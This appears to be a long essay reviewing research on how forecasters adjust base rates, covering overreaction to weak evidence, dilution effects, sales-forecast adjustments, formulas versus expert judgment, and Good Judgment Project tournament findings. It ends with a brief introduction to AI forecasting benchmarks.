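Most evidence about a distant technology is weak. A new funding round or an optimistic interview changes the odds slightly, if at all. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, the economists Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024) tested how people respond to evidence of different strengths. They told 500 participants that a computer had picked one of two decks with equal probability. One deck had more diamonds and the other had more spades. Participants saw one card from the chosen deck and stated the chance that it came from each deck. If diamonds make up 60% of one deck and 40% of the other, seeing a diamond multiplies the odds of the first deck by 1.5, so the correct answer is 60% for that deck.

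Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, but the size of the move varied too little with the strength of the evidence. People treated the weakest cards as more than twice as informative as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as informative. The crossover came at a card that should have moved them from 50% to 64%, a factor of about 1.8. The researchers fitted a curve to the answers,

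$$\hat S=0.88\,S^{0.76}$$

where $S$ is the true strength of the evidence in log-odds and $\hat S$ is the strength that people gave it. A card that should have raised the chance from 50% to 52.5% raised it, on this curve, to about 54%.

Earlier experiments had mostly found that people react too little to evidence. A survey of the field covered about 500 experimental treatments in 21 papers, but none of the papers that showed people one such signal had used evidence that should shift the odds by less than a factor of 1.5. Augenblick and colleagues suggest that people know which way the evidence points but are unsure how strong it is, so they shade their estimate toward a middling strength. They would then overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. This is shrinkage toward a typical signal instead of toward zero.

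The same pattern appeared in less artificial settings. Five hundred basketball fans estimated a team's chance of winning before and after a basket. On average, they overreacted to baskets in the first quarter and underreacted in the fourth. In about 5 million transactions on a sports betting market and some 20 years of prices for stock-index options, probabilities moved too much when the outcome was far off. In the options market, the excess movement ended about two weeks before the contracts expired. These outcomes were only hours or months away, so the results don't show how people forecast a technology decades ahead. But if evidence is weaker when the outcome is further off, overreaction should be at least as common in those forecasts.

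People also overvalue weak evidence when they have to pay for it. In an earlier version of the paper, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) sold participants up to three cards before they answered. Most bought at least one card when the cards were too weak to be worth the price. When the cards were strong enough that buying all three was best, 81% bought fewer. With practice, participants overweighted weak cards a little less.

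If forecasters size weak adjustments as the participants did, the error grows quickly when the adjustments all point the same way. Eight pieces of evidence that each multiply the odds by 1.1 should move a 10% base rate to 19%, but on the fitted curve they move it to 27%. When weak evidence points both ways, the errors partly cancel.

In the model in *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* (Bastianello and Imas, 2026), people who neglect several features of a problem at once can overreact to strong evidence too. Fan, Liang and Peng (2021) found in *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* that participants underreacted when they inferred the state of affairs behind a signal and overreacted when they used the signal to revise a forecast. Stories may add to the overreaction. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), an experiment on narratives and beliefs, estimated how strongly people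 react to evidence, with 1 as the correct strength. Among people whose answers best fitted ordinary updating, the estimate was 2.1 for evidence from an urn and 3.3 in a condition with a story. People the model classed as following a different updating rule reacted about twice as strongly as they should have in both conditions.

### When extra facts dilute a forecast

Other experiments found the opposite error. Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley showed in 1981 that irrelevant facts can weaken the effect of a relevant one. People who learned how many hours a week a student studied predicted grades far from the average. When they also learned something useless, such as how many plants the student kept, their predictions moved back toward the average. Psychologists call this the *dilution effect*.

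Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, measured how irrelevant facts affect predictions. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict the grade average of a student called Robert, who studied either 3 or 31 hours a week, and told them to answer 3.0, the campus average, if they had nothing useful to go on. Predictions based on study hours alone were 0.575 grade points from the campus average. When the undergraduates were also given facts such as that Robert played tennis a few times a month or thought of himself as cheerful, the gap fell to 0.315.

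Some participants expected to explain their reasoning in an interview afterwards, and their gap fell from 0.62 to 0.11. In their notes, one read Robert's short relationships as emotional instability that would hurt his grades, another took his cheerfulness for superficiality, and a third decided that tennis meant he had energy. The gap shrank because accountability made people work harder to find meaning in every fact, including the worthless ones. When the added facts were relevant and pointed the same way, the accountable participants made bolder predictions than the others (0.78 against 0.67). A forecaster who writes out reasons for a critical audience is in a similar position and is likely to give every item on the list some weight.

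Researchers disagree about the cause of dilution. The usual explanation, described in *The Dilution Effect and Information Integration in Perceptual Decision Making*, is that people average pieces of evidence when they should add them. Shanteau's early demonstration fits this well. An experimenter drew beads from one of two boxes, one with 70% white beads and the other with 30%. After two white beads, people gave the mostly white box a 69% chance. After four more beads, two white and two red, they gave it 61%. The four extra beads cancel out, so the correct answer is 84% both times.

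*Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* offers a different explanation. When its participants judged likelihood ratios directly, they were accurate about the mixed evidence but overrated the strong clue when they saw it alone. In that case, the useless fact corrected an exaggeration. In *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, Peters and Rothbart found that irrelevant facts dilute the prediction when they make Robert seem less like a typical hard worker, but can strengthen it when they fit the stereotype. A vivid detail that suits the story of a breakthrough technology could therefore raise a forecast without carrying any information.

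Dilution pulls a forecast toward the base rate, while overreaction to weak evidence pushes it away. Augenblick and colleagues found both effects in their data. Participants overreacted to weak evidence, but they reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength. For people who form a single overall impression, dilution therefore offsets some of the overreaction. Forecasters who size each adjustment separately and add up the log-odds lose this offset, because every adjustment counts in full, and those based on weak evidence are still too large. Adding avoids the averaging mistake, but it may produce more extreme forecasts than intuition does unless the forecaster also shrinks the total.

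More detail can also make forecasts worse. *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* reports 19 experiments in which 10,895 people made 415,960 predictions about 724 professional sports games. People who first predicted details, such as how many hits each baseball team would get, were worse at predicting the winner because they gave less weight to the information that mattered. The psychologist Paul Slovic gave eight horse-racing handicappers between 5 and 40 facts about each horse. As he gave them more facts, their average accuracy stayed the same but their confidence rose steadily. In *Effects of amount of information on predictions of uncertain quantities*, however, people with more information predicted more accurately and were less overconfident.

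### What the arithmetic assumes

The conclusion that eight speculative adjustments do little good depends most on the assumption that their true effects are independent. The features might instead share a real cause. For example, a technology might attract investment and talent and pass its early tests because it is easier to build than its reference class. If the true effects also have a correlation of 0.3, with each effect still measured as what it adds to the others, the bare base rate is off by 2.49 instead of 1.41. The best fraction of the sum to apply rises from 18% to 41%, which cuts the error to 1.91. Applying the full sum gives an error of 2.99, still worse than making no adjustment. Two forecasters who agree about how noisy their guesses are can therefore disagree about how far to move, if one attributes the encouraging signs to a common source in the technology and the other to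 the forecaster's enthusiasm.

The formula also shrinks every adjustment toward zero, which makes sense if a feature could have pointed either way. When a forecaster is sure that a feature raises the chance, the estimate should shrink toward the average effect of such features, which is above zero. That average is hard to know. The card players behaved as if a typical piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about 1.8, which was much too high for most of the weak evidence they saw.

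The remedy also requires values for τ and σ, and it works less well the more wrong they are. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) notes that shrinkage with the wrong prior doesn't fully remove the bias from the optimizer's curse. A company that runs hundreds of online experiments can estimate τ from the spread of their results. A technology forecaster can start with features whose effects have been measured. In the pet survey, living in a rural area multiplied the odds by 1.5 and being married by 1.14, which suggests a τ of about 0.3. If estimates there had an error of 0.6, the best fraction of a single adjustment to apply would be 20%.

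To find σ, several people can estimate the same factor without consulting each other. If three forecasters answer 1.2, 2 and 3.5, the standard deviation of the logarithms of their answers is about 0.54. This is a minimum for σ, because the spread doesn't include any error that all three share.

The Brier score weights errors differently from squared error in log-odds. If the true chance is 10%, forecasts of 31% and 2.6% are about equally wrong in log-odds, but the high one adds about eight times as much to the expected Brier score. Effects that average zero in log-odds can also change the average probability. Around a 10% starting point, eight independent effects, each with a standard deviation of τ = 0.5 in log-odds, give an average chance of about 16%. If 10% is the true frequency across the whole reference class, the adjustments should start from a somewhat lower number.

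## Evidence from business forecasts and prediction formulas

To shrink an adjustment by the right amount, a forecaster has to know how noisy such adjustments usually are, and technology forecasters have few past adjustments to learn from. Companies that make or sell goods have thousands. Their software predicts next month's sales of each product from its past sales, staff change some of the predictions, and the company learns the actual sales within weeks. Companies store both the original and the adjusted predictions, so researchers can compare their accuracy.

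### Sales forecasts in four companies

Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, collected more than 60,000 such forecasts from four British-based companies: a food company, a drug company, a maker of cleaning products and a national retailer. They also interviewed the forecasters and sat in on the meetings where managers approved changes. On average, the companies adjusted 75% of their forecasts. The food company adjusted 91% and the retailer only about 8%, but the retailer had to make over 26,000 forecasts a week. In an earlier paper on the same companies, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) counted 66,068 forecasts. The retailer supplied 55,740 of these, so staff adjusted only 19% overall. The evidence on adjustment comes from about 13,000 forecasts, 7,405 of them from the three manufacturers.

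Some of these adjustments had little to do with information. A consultant told the researchers that managers change more of the forecasts early in a meeting and accept the later ones as they get tired. Staff could also explain almost any movement in sales. For example, they said customers had stocked up this year because they expected a price rise, but had not done so before the previous rise because interest rates were high.

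The researchers measured error as the gap between forecast and actual sales, divided by actual sales. Excluding the retailer, adjustments reduced the average error by 3.6 percentage points. The 2006 paper shows that upward and downward adjustments had different results.

| Adjusted forecasts | Number | Average error, before and after | Median error, before and after | Adjusted in the wrong direction |
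|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 4,013 | 29.1% → 39.6% | 20.2% → 17.6% | 34.4% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 3,392 | 46.9% → 26.6% | 20.7% → 15.7% | 28.3% |
| Retailer, raised | 3,049 | 32.1% → 64.9% | 21.2% → 43.2% | 50.6% |
| Retailer, lowered | 2,409 | 40.9% → 28.5% | 25.0% → 20.9% | 20.5% |

The manufacturers' staff increased the average error by 10.5 points when they raised forecasts and reduced it by 20.3 points when they lowered them, which gives the 3.6-point gain when averaged over all the adjusted forecasts. Fildes and Goodwin wrote that banning upward adjustments would have improved accuracy by over 20 points, but that figure covers only the lowered forecasts. Averaged over all 7,405 adjusted forecasts, the improvement would be about 9 points.

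The averages probably exaggerate the difference between raising and lowering forecasts, because they measure error as a percentage of actual sales. A company that forecasts 400 sales and makes 100 has an error of 300%, while one that forecasts 100 and makes 400 has an error of 75%. A few large overestimates can therefore dominate the average. By the median, the manufacturers' upward adjustments helped a little. The share of adjustments in the wrong direction doesn't depend on this measure of error, and it shows a narrower gap, at 34% against 28%.

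Larger adjustments were in the right direction more often. When the manufacturers' staff raised a forecast by less than the typical amount, the direction was right 55% of the time, little better than chance. For larger increases, it was right 74% of the time. The figures for small and large reductions were 63% and 79%. Fildes and Goodwin suggest that making a large adjustment takes courage because senior managers notice when it goes wrong, so people do it only when they have reliable information that isn't available to the software.

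The researchers blame optimism for most of the errors in direction. They checked whether staff had instead misjudged the timing, for example by expecting a promotion to raise sales a month before it did. If timing were the problem, the next month's adjustment should usually have been right. But of the upward adjustments that followed a wrong one, 43% were also wrong.

### How much of an adjustment to keep

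In the 2006 paper, Fildes and colleagues also used real sales to estimate the best fraction of an adjustment to apply. They fitted a formula to most of the data, with one weight for the software's forecast and another for the adjustment. For the manufacturers, the best weight on the adjustment was 45% for upward adjustments and 99% for downward ones. For the retailer, it was 27% for upward adjustments and 62% for downward ones.

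They then tested these weights on later forecasts that they had left out of the fitting. For forecasts that the manufacturers' staff had raised, the weights cut the average error from 42.5% to 32.9%. The software's forecasts had an average error of 32.3%, so upward adjustments did not improve on the software by that measure, even when shrunk to the best size. The median error of the reweighted forecasts was 18.9%, lower than the software's 21.0%.

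Halving every adjustment worked less well. It cut the average error on the manufacturers' raised forecasts to 38.1%, but increased the error on their lowered forecasts from 29.8% to 49.3%, because the downward adjustments had been about right. Shrinking every adjustment by the same factor therefore discards useful information along with the noise. A forecaster needs separate track records for different kinds of reasons, such as a signed contract and enthusiasm in the sales department.

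The evidence on small adjustments is mixed. The journal version, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), reported that small adjustments often made forecasts less accurate. But when the 2006 paper tested a ban on the smaller half of all adjustments, the manufacturers' average error rose for both upward and downward adjustments. Many small reductions were in the right direction but did not go far enough. The main benefit of such a ban would be to save time.

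### What the retailer was forecasting

The retailer's staff doubled the average error when they raised forecasts, and 83% of those increases were too large or in the wrong direction. But Fildes and Goodwin found that the staff were often estimating how much stock would keep the shop from running out, rather than predicting sales. If the software predicted sales of 500, they might enter 550 to cover a busy week, and the researchers then scored the 550 as a failed prediction of sales.

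The staff called both numbers "forecasts", so other managers could mistake one for the other. The staff had also never worked out what risk of an empty shelf was worth paying to avoid. People seem to mix stock targets into their forecasts even when the task is clear. *Service-level anchoring in demand forecasting* (Fahimnia, Tan and Tahirov, 2024) describes earlier experiments in which participants let a target for keeping products in stock influence their sales forecasts, although the researchers had told them to give the most likely sales and rewarded them for accuracy.

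The retailer's software also gave staff a poor starting point, with a higher average error than a no-change forecast, which simply repeats the latest sales. When staff lowered a software forecast, they cut the error from 40.9% to 28.5%, but a no-change forecast would have cut it to 24.5%. Some of the benefit of adjusting therefore came from correcting a bad starting number, and a better starting number would have helped more.

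### Six studies together

Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, applied the same analysis to about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Adjustment improved accuracy and reduced bias for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when they were large. Results varied widely between studies. Fahimnia and colleagues, citing an earlier version of the paper, report that the rate of improvement in accuracy ranged from 16.5% in one dataset to 84.4% in another.

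The reanalysis weakens Fildes and Goodwin's explanation for the success of large adjustments. If people adjusted because they had information that the software lacked, the size and direction of their changes should reflect that information. Fildes and colleagues found only weak evidence of this. Forecasters seemed to respond to irrelevant cues, or to ones of little use in predicting future sales. Statistically correcting the forecasters' usual bias improved the adjusted forecasts, as the fitted weights had in the four companies.

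### Formulas and the broken leg

Psychologists had been arguing about human adjustment since 1954, when Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl compared professionals' opinions with fixed formulas, which combine the facts the same way every time, for predicting such things as whether a patient will recover or a prisoner will reoffend. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that formulas almost always did as well as professionals or better. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in a third to a half of the studies, and professionals in 6% to 16%.

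Formulas predict better than experts partly because they are consistent. Researchers can fit a formula to one expert's past predictions, so that it contains only that expert's way of weighing the facts, and then compare its accuracy with the expert's. Armstrong, Green and Graefe (2015), in *Golden Rule of Forecasting*, count eleven such studies. The formula was more accurate than the expert's unaided judgment in eight of them and less accurate in one. People get tired or distracted and weigh the same fact differently on different days, which adds error even when their general approach is sound.

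Meehl allowed that a forecaster should sometimes override a formula. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and the forecaster then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. The forecaster should override the formula here because the fact is certain, its effect is obvious, and the formula doesn't account for it. If the chance falls to about 2%, the odds have changed by a factor of roughly 450. Few pieces of news about a distant technology justify a change nearly that large.

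People who are allowed to make exceptions to a formula tend to make too many. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), in *Clinical versus actuarial judgment*, observed that clinicians who could override a formula made more wrong changes than right ones. Business forecasters behave similarly. In laboratory studies summarized in the 2006 paper, people adjusted statistical forecasts without any extra information, and some continued after a screen showed them that the changes were costing them money.

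Armstrong and colleagues describe an experiment in which 48 people revised statistical sales forecasts. With no instructions, they changed 85% of the forecasts. When they had to pick a reason from a list, they changed only 35%, and their median error fell from 10% to 3.6%. Leaving the forecasts alone would still have been slightly more accurate. In another review they cite, adjustments helped in six of eight studies where the people making them knew the field, but in only one of seven where they didn't.

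### Complexity and the number of factors

There also seems to be direct evidence against making many adjustments. Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, gathered 97 comparisons of simple and complex methods from 32 papers. The simple method did as well or better in 84% of the comparisons. In the 25 papers that gave usable numbers, complex methods had 27% more error on average.

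But Green and Armstrong call a method simple if the forecast's users can understand it, and they exclude the number of variables from their definition. A base rate with twenty small changes, each explained in a sentence, could count as simple. They also set aside studies colleagues sent them that equated complexity with the number of variables. So the 27% figure doesn't show whether twenty adjustments are worse than two. Green and Armstrong also call their assessments crude, and they judged for themselves which methods were complex. Their most recent contest between neural networks and simpler methods dates from 2011, so the figure is weak evidence about current AI systems.

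One comparison does vary the number of factors. Researchers predicted the audience share of televised sports events with formulas fitted to 34 earlier programs. A formula with one variable had 37% less error than two formulas that were more complex, one of which used all three available variables. With so few programs, the extra weights mostly fitted chance patterns in the sample.

Armstrong and colleagues have a different rule, which they call the Golden Rule. It tells forecasters to be conservative, meaning that forecasts should be consistent with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. They first defined being conservative as predicting less change when uncertain, but dropped that definition because predicting less change sometimes contradicts what is known. For example, Moore's Law, the observation that computer performance doubles about every two years, had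 held for half a century when they wrote, so assuming without strong evidence that it would weaken would not have been conservative.

Armstrong and colleagues derive 28 guidelines from this rule and report that 102 of 105 relevant papers support them, though they selected and scored the papers themselves. What counts as known is also open to dispute, since they use the rule to dismiss the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's warming forecasts. The two guidelines most relevant here are that forecasters should use all the important variables and avoid unstructured adjustments. Armstrong and colleagues thus accept the use of many factors but object to a person deciding afresh each time how much each one counts.

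### Twenty-seven predictors of an election

The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that a formula that gives every variable the same weight can predict about as well as one with carefully fitted weights, and better than an expert. This requires someone to choose sensible variables and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction.

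The method first puts all the variables on one scale by subtracting each variable's average and dividing by its standard deviation. If $z_i$ is variable $i$ on that scale and $s_i$ is +1 or −1 according to its known direction, the forecast is

$$\hat y=a+b\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i z_i$$

The forecaster estimates only $a$ and $b$ from past cases, however many variables there are. A regression with 27 variables has 28 coefficients to estimate, and ten past elections are too few to estimate that many.

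Equal weights work because moderate errors in weighting reduce accuracy only slightly. If two independent variables matter and one deserves twice the weight of the other, an index that weights them equally still has a correlation of 0.95 with the ideal index. Mistakes about direction do far more harm. If all the variables matter equally and the forecaster gets the direction of a third of them wrong, the correlation falls to 0.33. The manufacturers' staff got the direction wrong a third of the time when they raised sales forecasts.

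Graefe (2015), in *Improving forecasts using equally weighted predictors*, argues that fitted weights are useful with large, reliable datasets and few variables, but of little value with small, noisy datasets. Data on presidential elections are small and noisy. Green and Armstrong report that Graefe gave equal weights to the variables within each of nine established models for predicting the US vote, which cut the average error by 5%. He then combined all 27 different variables from the nine models (Armstrong and colleagues count 29) into a single equal-weights index. Over the ten elections from 1976 to 2012, the index's error was 48% lower than the typical model's and 29% lower than the best model's.

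This is the strongest evidence for using many factors, but it covers only ten elections. The variables also came from political scientists' published models, so someone had probably already discarded many that didn't match earlier elections. In a wider test with eight US and two Australian models, Graefe, Green and Armstrong (2016) found that an index of all the variables cut the error by 26% on average, while averaging the models' forecasts cut it by 25%. Much of the benefit of a long list may therefore come from averaging out the errors of several shorter ones.

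Shrinking the fitted weights toward zero did not improve accuracy in that test, but making them equal reduced error by 10%. This doesn't contradict the case for shrinking speculative adjustments, because these weights were fitted to measured outcomes. It suggests that when a forecaster trusts the direction of the factors but not their relative importance, weighting them equally is safer.

### From next month's sales to the coming decades

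The sales data can't show whether adjusting for eight small reasons is less accurate than adjusting for one, because the companies recorded only the total change to each forecast, not the number of reasons behind it. The companies also didn't estimate the effect of each reason separately, which the 2006 paper warns can lead to counting the same information twice. A technology forecaster who writes down each adjustment and the reason for it can at least look for overlap and keep the separate track records that the sales planners lacked.

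Large adjustments deserve less trust in long-run forecasts than in these companies' forecasts. A sales planner who made a large adjustment faced questions from managers within weeks, but someone who predicts a technology's arrival in 2050 may never have to answer for it. A large adjustment to a long-run forecast therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the forecaster has good information.

Fast feedback helped less than one might expect, and slow feedback is unlikely to help. Armstrong and colleagues cite a study of managers in 21 countries who adjusted 99.7% of their drug-sales forecasts, and still adjusted 98.4% after learning that their adjustments were doing harm. The companies that Fildes and Goodwin studied got results every week or month, but their software didn't clearly display past errors, and nobody reviewed why adjustments had gone the wrong way. The four-company analysis covers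 only forecasts for the next week or month, so it doesn't measure how much worse people do at predicting decades ahead.

The reluctance to raise forecasts doesn't carry over directly to technology either. Sales staff hope for high sales, so their optimism pushes forecasts up. An inventor's optimism makes the forecast arrival date of a technology too early. Someone worried about a disaster may overstate its probability because underestimating it seems the worse mistake, as the retailer's staff raised their forecasts to avoid empty shelves. A forecaster needs to consider which error they would find more comfortable and check adjustments in that direction more carefully.

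The case for leaving the starting forecast alone is also weaker for new technologies. Sales software bases its forecasts on a record of the same product's sales, yet the planners still improved those forecasts most where the software's errors were largest. Davidson's estimate of a 2.6% chance of AGI in the next decade has no comparable record behind it, so a well-informed forecaster has far more to add.

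Equal weighting only partly applies to long-run technology forecasts. A forecaster can list twelve indicators of whether a technology is close, decide in advance what would count as favorable for each, and count the favorable ones. Nine out of twelve is more encouraging than five. But Graefe could use past elections to convert a score into a share of the vote, whereas AGI forecasters have no past arrivals from which to estimate how much each additional favorable indicator should raise the probability.

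## How tournament forecasters adjust, and with what results

Forecasting tournaments resemble the task of adjusting a probability for a one-off event more closely than sales records do. Thousands of people answer the same questions about politics or economics, can revise their answers at any time, and receive a Brier score once the outcome is known. The largest record comes from tournaments sponsored from 2011 to 2015 by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a US government research agency. Satopää (2023), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, counts over a million forecasts by more than 20,000 people on more than 500 questions.

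### The Good Judgment Project

Five university-based teams competed to produce the most accurate probabilities. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, won. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's first two years. Volunteers forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. According to *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organizers chose questions for which a reasonable forecast lay between 10% and 90%.

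One question from September 2011 was whether a confrontation in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by the end of December. The best forecasters started at about 20%, the base rate for a four-month period, and lowered their forecasts as the weeks passed. If such clashes are equally likely on any day, a 20% chance over four months falls to about 11% at the halfway point and to under 4% with twenty days left. At that point, a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on the question, worse than the 1.31 scored by untrained people working alone, on Brier's original scale of 0 to 2. Because the better method can do worse on a single question, as it did here, the researchers needed hundreds of questions to compare methods.

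Some volunteers in a four-year forecasting tournament were randomly assigned to training that took under an hour. It taught them to look for reference classes, average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and neglect of base rates. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) report in *Developing expert political judgment* that training improved the average score every year, by between 6% and 12%. In the second year, trained forecasters scored 0.34 and untrained ones 0.39, where lower is better.

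The project also put its top 2% of forecasters, the superforecasters, into teams the following year. Mellers and colleagues compared the groups' second-year scores as the questions went on.

| Group, second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
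| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

Answering 50% on every yes-or-no question scores 0.50 on this scale, so ordinary volunteers knew little in the first week. Superforecasters were as accurate in the first week as untrained individuals were in the last.

These results cover months rather than decades, and evidence over several years is scarcer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and subject experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

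### Comparison classes

In the fourth year, trained forecasters who explained a forecast could tick boxes to show which of ten taught principles they had used. Chang and colleagues compared the scores of the resulting 6,714 explanations, where lower is better. The 580 that cited comparison classes, the project's term for reference classes, averaged 0.17, compared with 0.37 for explanations with no box ticked and 0.49 for those from untrained forecasters. Comparison classes were the only principle with a statistically significant link to better scores. Explanations that cited "adjust and update" averaged 0.44, about the same as all explanations with a box ticked.

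The forecasters chose when to use each principle, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of using comparison classes. People probably look for past cases when good ones exist, and questions with good past cases may be easier. Only the training package as a whole was randomly assigned, and Chang and colleagues warn against concluding that its other parts did nothing.

Chang and colleagues also give an example of what happens without a comparison class. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies rated it highly probable that the country had weapons programs, and policymakers took this as certain. About 13% of the world's countries had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and 3 of 18 countries in the Middle East did. The evidence would have to multiply the odds by 95 to raise the probability from 3 in 18 to 95%. The researchers found no record that the analysts had considered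 a base rate.

### Small and frequent revisions

Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied how 515 of the project's forecasters revised their answers to 481 questions. The average forecaster made two forecasts per question, and the second differed from the first by about 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and changed their answer by 11 points at a time.

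The researchers divided the 515 forecasters into four groups by how often and how much they revised their predictions, then scored the groups on a separate set of questions. People who made small, frequent revisions scored 0.292, and those who made large, infrequent ones scored 0.432. The two mixed groups fell in between. The pattern held whether or not a question ended in a change.

Forecasters who made small revisions were more accurate, mostly because their first forecasts were closer to the truth and they had less to correct. Frequent revisers were no more accurate than others at the start, but they improved more while a question was open. They also clicked on more news links and knew more about politics.

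Atanasov and colleagues tested whether forecasters should make smaller adjustments by recalculating each person's forecasts as if every revision had been 30% smaller. The final scores got worse by up to 4%. Making the revisions 20–30% larger improved scores by 0.3%. About 65% of the forecasters would have gained from larger revisions and 25% from smaller ones. On another measure, however, most forecasters' probabilities moved around too much, given how uncertain they were at the start. Both can be true because a forecaster can swing back and forth and still stop short of the right answer.

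This result differs from that for the drug and food companies, whose staff would have done better to keep less than half of each upward adjustment. Atanasov and colleagues suggest two reasons. Tournament forecasters were revising their own earlier estimates, so they could better judge how much to trust them than sales staff could with a computer's forecast. They were also competing only on accuracy, while sales staff may make small changes to look diligent.

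### News over time and reasons at one moment

The studies of revisions measure how forecasters respond to new events, for example by lowering a probability after a ceasefire. They show little about starting a new question and adjusting the base rate for each of, say, ten considerations that were already available, which is what most long-run technology forecasts involve.

The project recorded each probability and its date, but not how many considerations lay behind it. Nobody randomly assigned some forecasters to use two considerations and others to use ten. The forecasters who made small revisions owed their advantage to their first forecasts, so the step that matters most here is how they reached those forecasts, and the data on it are the thinnest. A first forecast of 15% could be a base rate that the forecaster left alone, or the result of a dozen adjustments that nearly cancelled out.

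More revisions may also bring diminishing returns. Among superforecasters, who already revised often, the link between revision frequency and accuracy was much weaker. Atanasov and colleagues suggest that past some point, extra revisions could stop helping or even do harm, because the forecaster starts responding to irrelevant news. But *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that rounding superforecasters' forecasts to the nearest five points made them less accurate, so their fine distinctions did carry information.

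### Noise

The most useful clue about repeated adjustments comes from *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021), which examines why some forecasters beat others. It separates three influences on a forecaster's score. Bias is a consistent tendency toward probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks the outcome, and noise is the variation that doesn't.

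They illustrate the terms by asking whether two fair coins will both land heads. The base rate is 25%. A forecaster who sees the first coin land should say 0% after tails and 50% after heads. Another forecaster sees an unrelated coin, mistakes it for the first and follows the same rule. Both forecasters average 25%, so neither is biased, but only the first has learned anything about the outcome. The table adds the expected Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale.

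| What the forecaster uses | Expected score |
|---|---|
| The base rate only | 0.1875 |
| One relevant coin | 0.125 |
| One irrelevant coin, taken as relevant | 0.25 |
| One relevant and one irrelevant coin, both taken as relevant | 0.25 |

The last forecaster says 100% after two heads and 0% otherwise. This forecast is less accurate than the base rate, even though half of the evidence behind it is good. A forecaster with a long list of considerations can fail in the same way if they can't tell which ones matter.

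Satopää and colleagues applied the model to tournament forecasts made thirty days before each outcome. Among people working alone, training cut the Brier score by about 7%, almost entirely by reducing noise. It barely reduced bias and left information unchanged. Compared with untrained individuals, superforecasters gained 23.5% from less noise, 15% from less bias and 8.1% from more information. The researchers estimate that removing all noise would improve an ordinary group's score by about half, roughly twice as much as removing all bias or supplying complete information.

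The researchers had expected a different result, because the project designed the training to correct biases and earlier articles credited superforecasters with spotting clues that others missed. Looking back, they think base rates may have steadied people's forecasts. The model counts any movement that doesn't track the outcome as noise, so some of that noise may be a systematic error that the model leaves out. In tests on simulated data, the model usually recovered the right values.

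Their figures also allow a rough comparison with the base rate alone. The status quo changed on about 19% of the questions. Giving every question a 19% chance of change would have produced an error score of about 0.15 on the 0-to-1 scale. Untrained individuals scored 0.21, trained individuals 0.19, trained teams 0.14 and superforecasters 0.08. Untrained and trained individuals therefore lost accuracy by departing from the base rate, while superforecasters roughly halved its error. No one knew the 19% in advance, but even a flat guess of 30% would have scored about 0.17 and beaten the trained individuals.

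### Why people turn down the base rate

People may ignore a base rate because it doesn't occur to them, or because they think this case is different. Kelly and Simmons tested both explanations with baseball in *People can take the outside view*. They paid 157 online workers five cents for each winner they picked correctly in 39 upcoming games. For each game, the workers also predicted which team would win most of 101 games between the same two teams. Unless a worker knew something special about the day, such as an injury, the team that would usually win was the better bet.

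All but two of the workers answered the two questions differently for at least one game, and on average they did so for 11 of the 39. Kelly and Simmons showed them the games where their answers differed and let them choose which set of answers would decide their pay. Of those who had predicted the single game first, 94% chose to be paid for their single-game predictions, compared with 78% of those who had first considered what usually happens.

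In a second experiment with 232 workers and 15 games, the figures were 73% and 58%. The workers also rated their confidence. Even those who chose to be paid for their single-game predictions were slightly more confident, on average, in the outside view that the usual winner would win that day than in their own predictions.

Thinking about the usual outcome first helped a little. The share of predictions that favored the team with the better record rose from 75.5% to 78.3% in the first experiment, and from 82.5% to 89.9% in the second. These were five-cent bets on single games, so they don't show how strongly the preference would affect a professional with more at stake. The results still support writing down the base rate before looking at the details.

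### AI systems reach the superforecasters

AI forecasting systems have now made far more scored forecasts than any human group. ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's benchmark, has 500 questions per round. Half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from templates and public data series, such as economic statistics or share prices. The other half are *market questions*, which the institute takes from prediction sites such as Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus.

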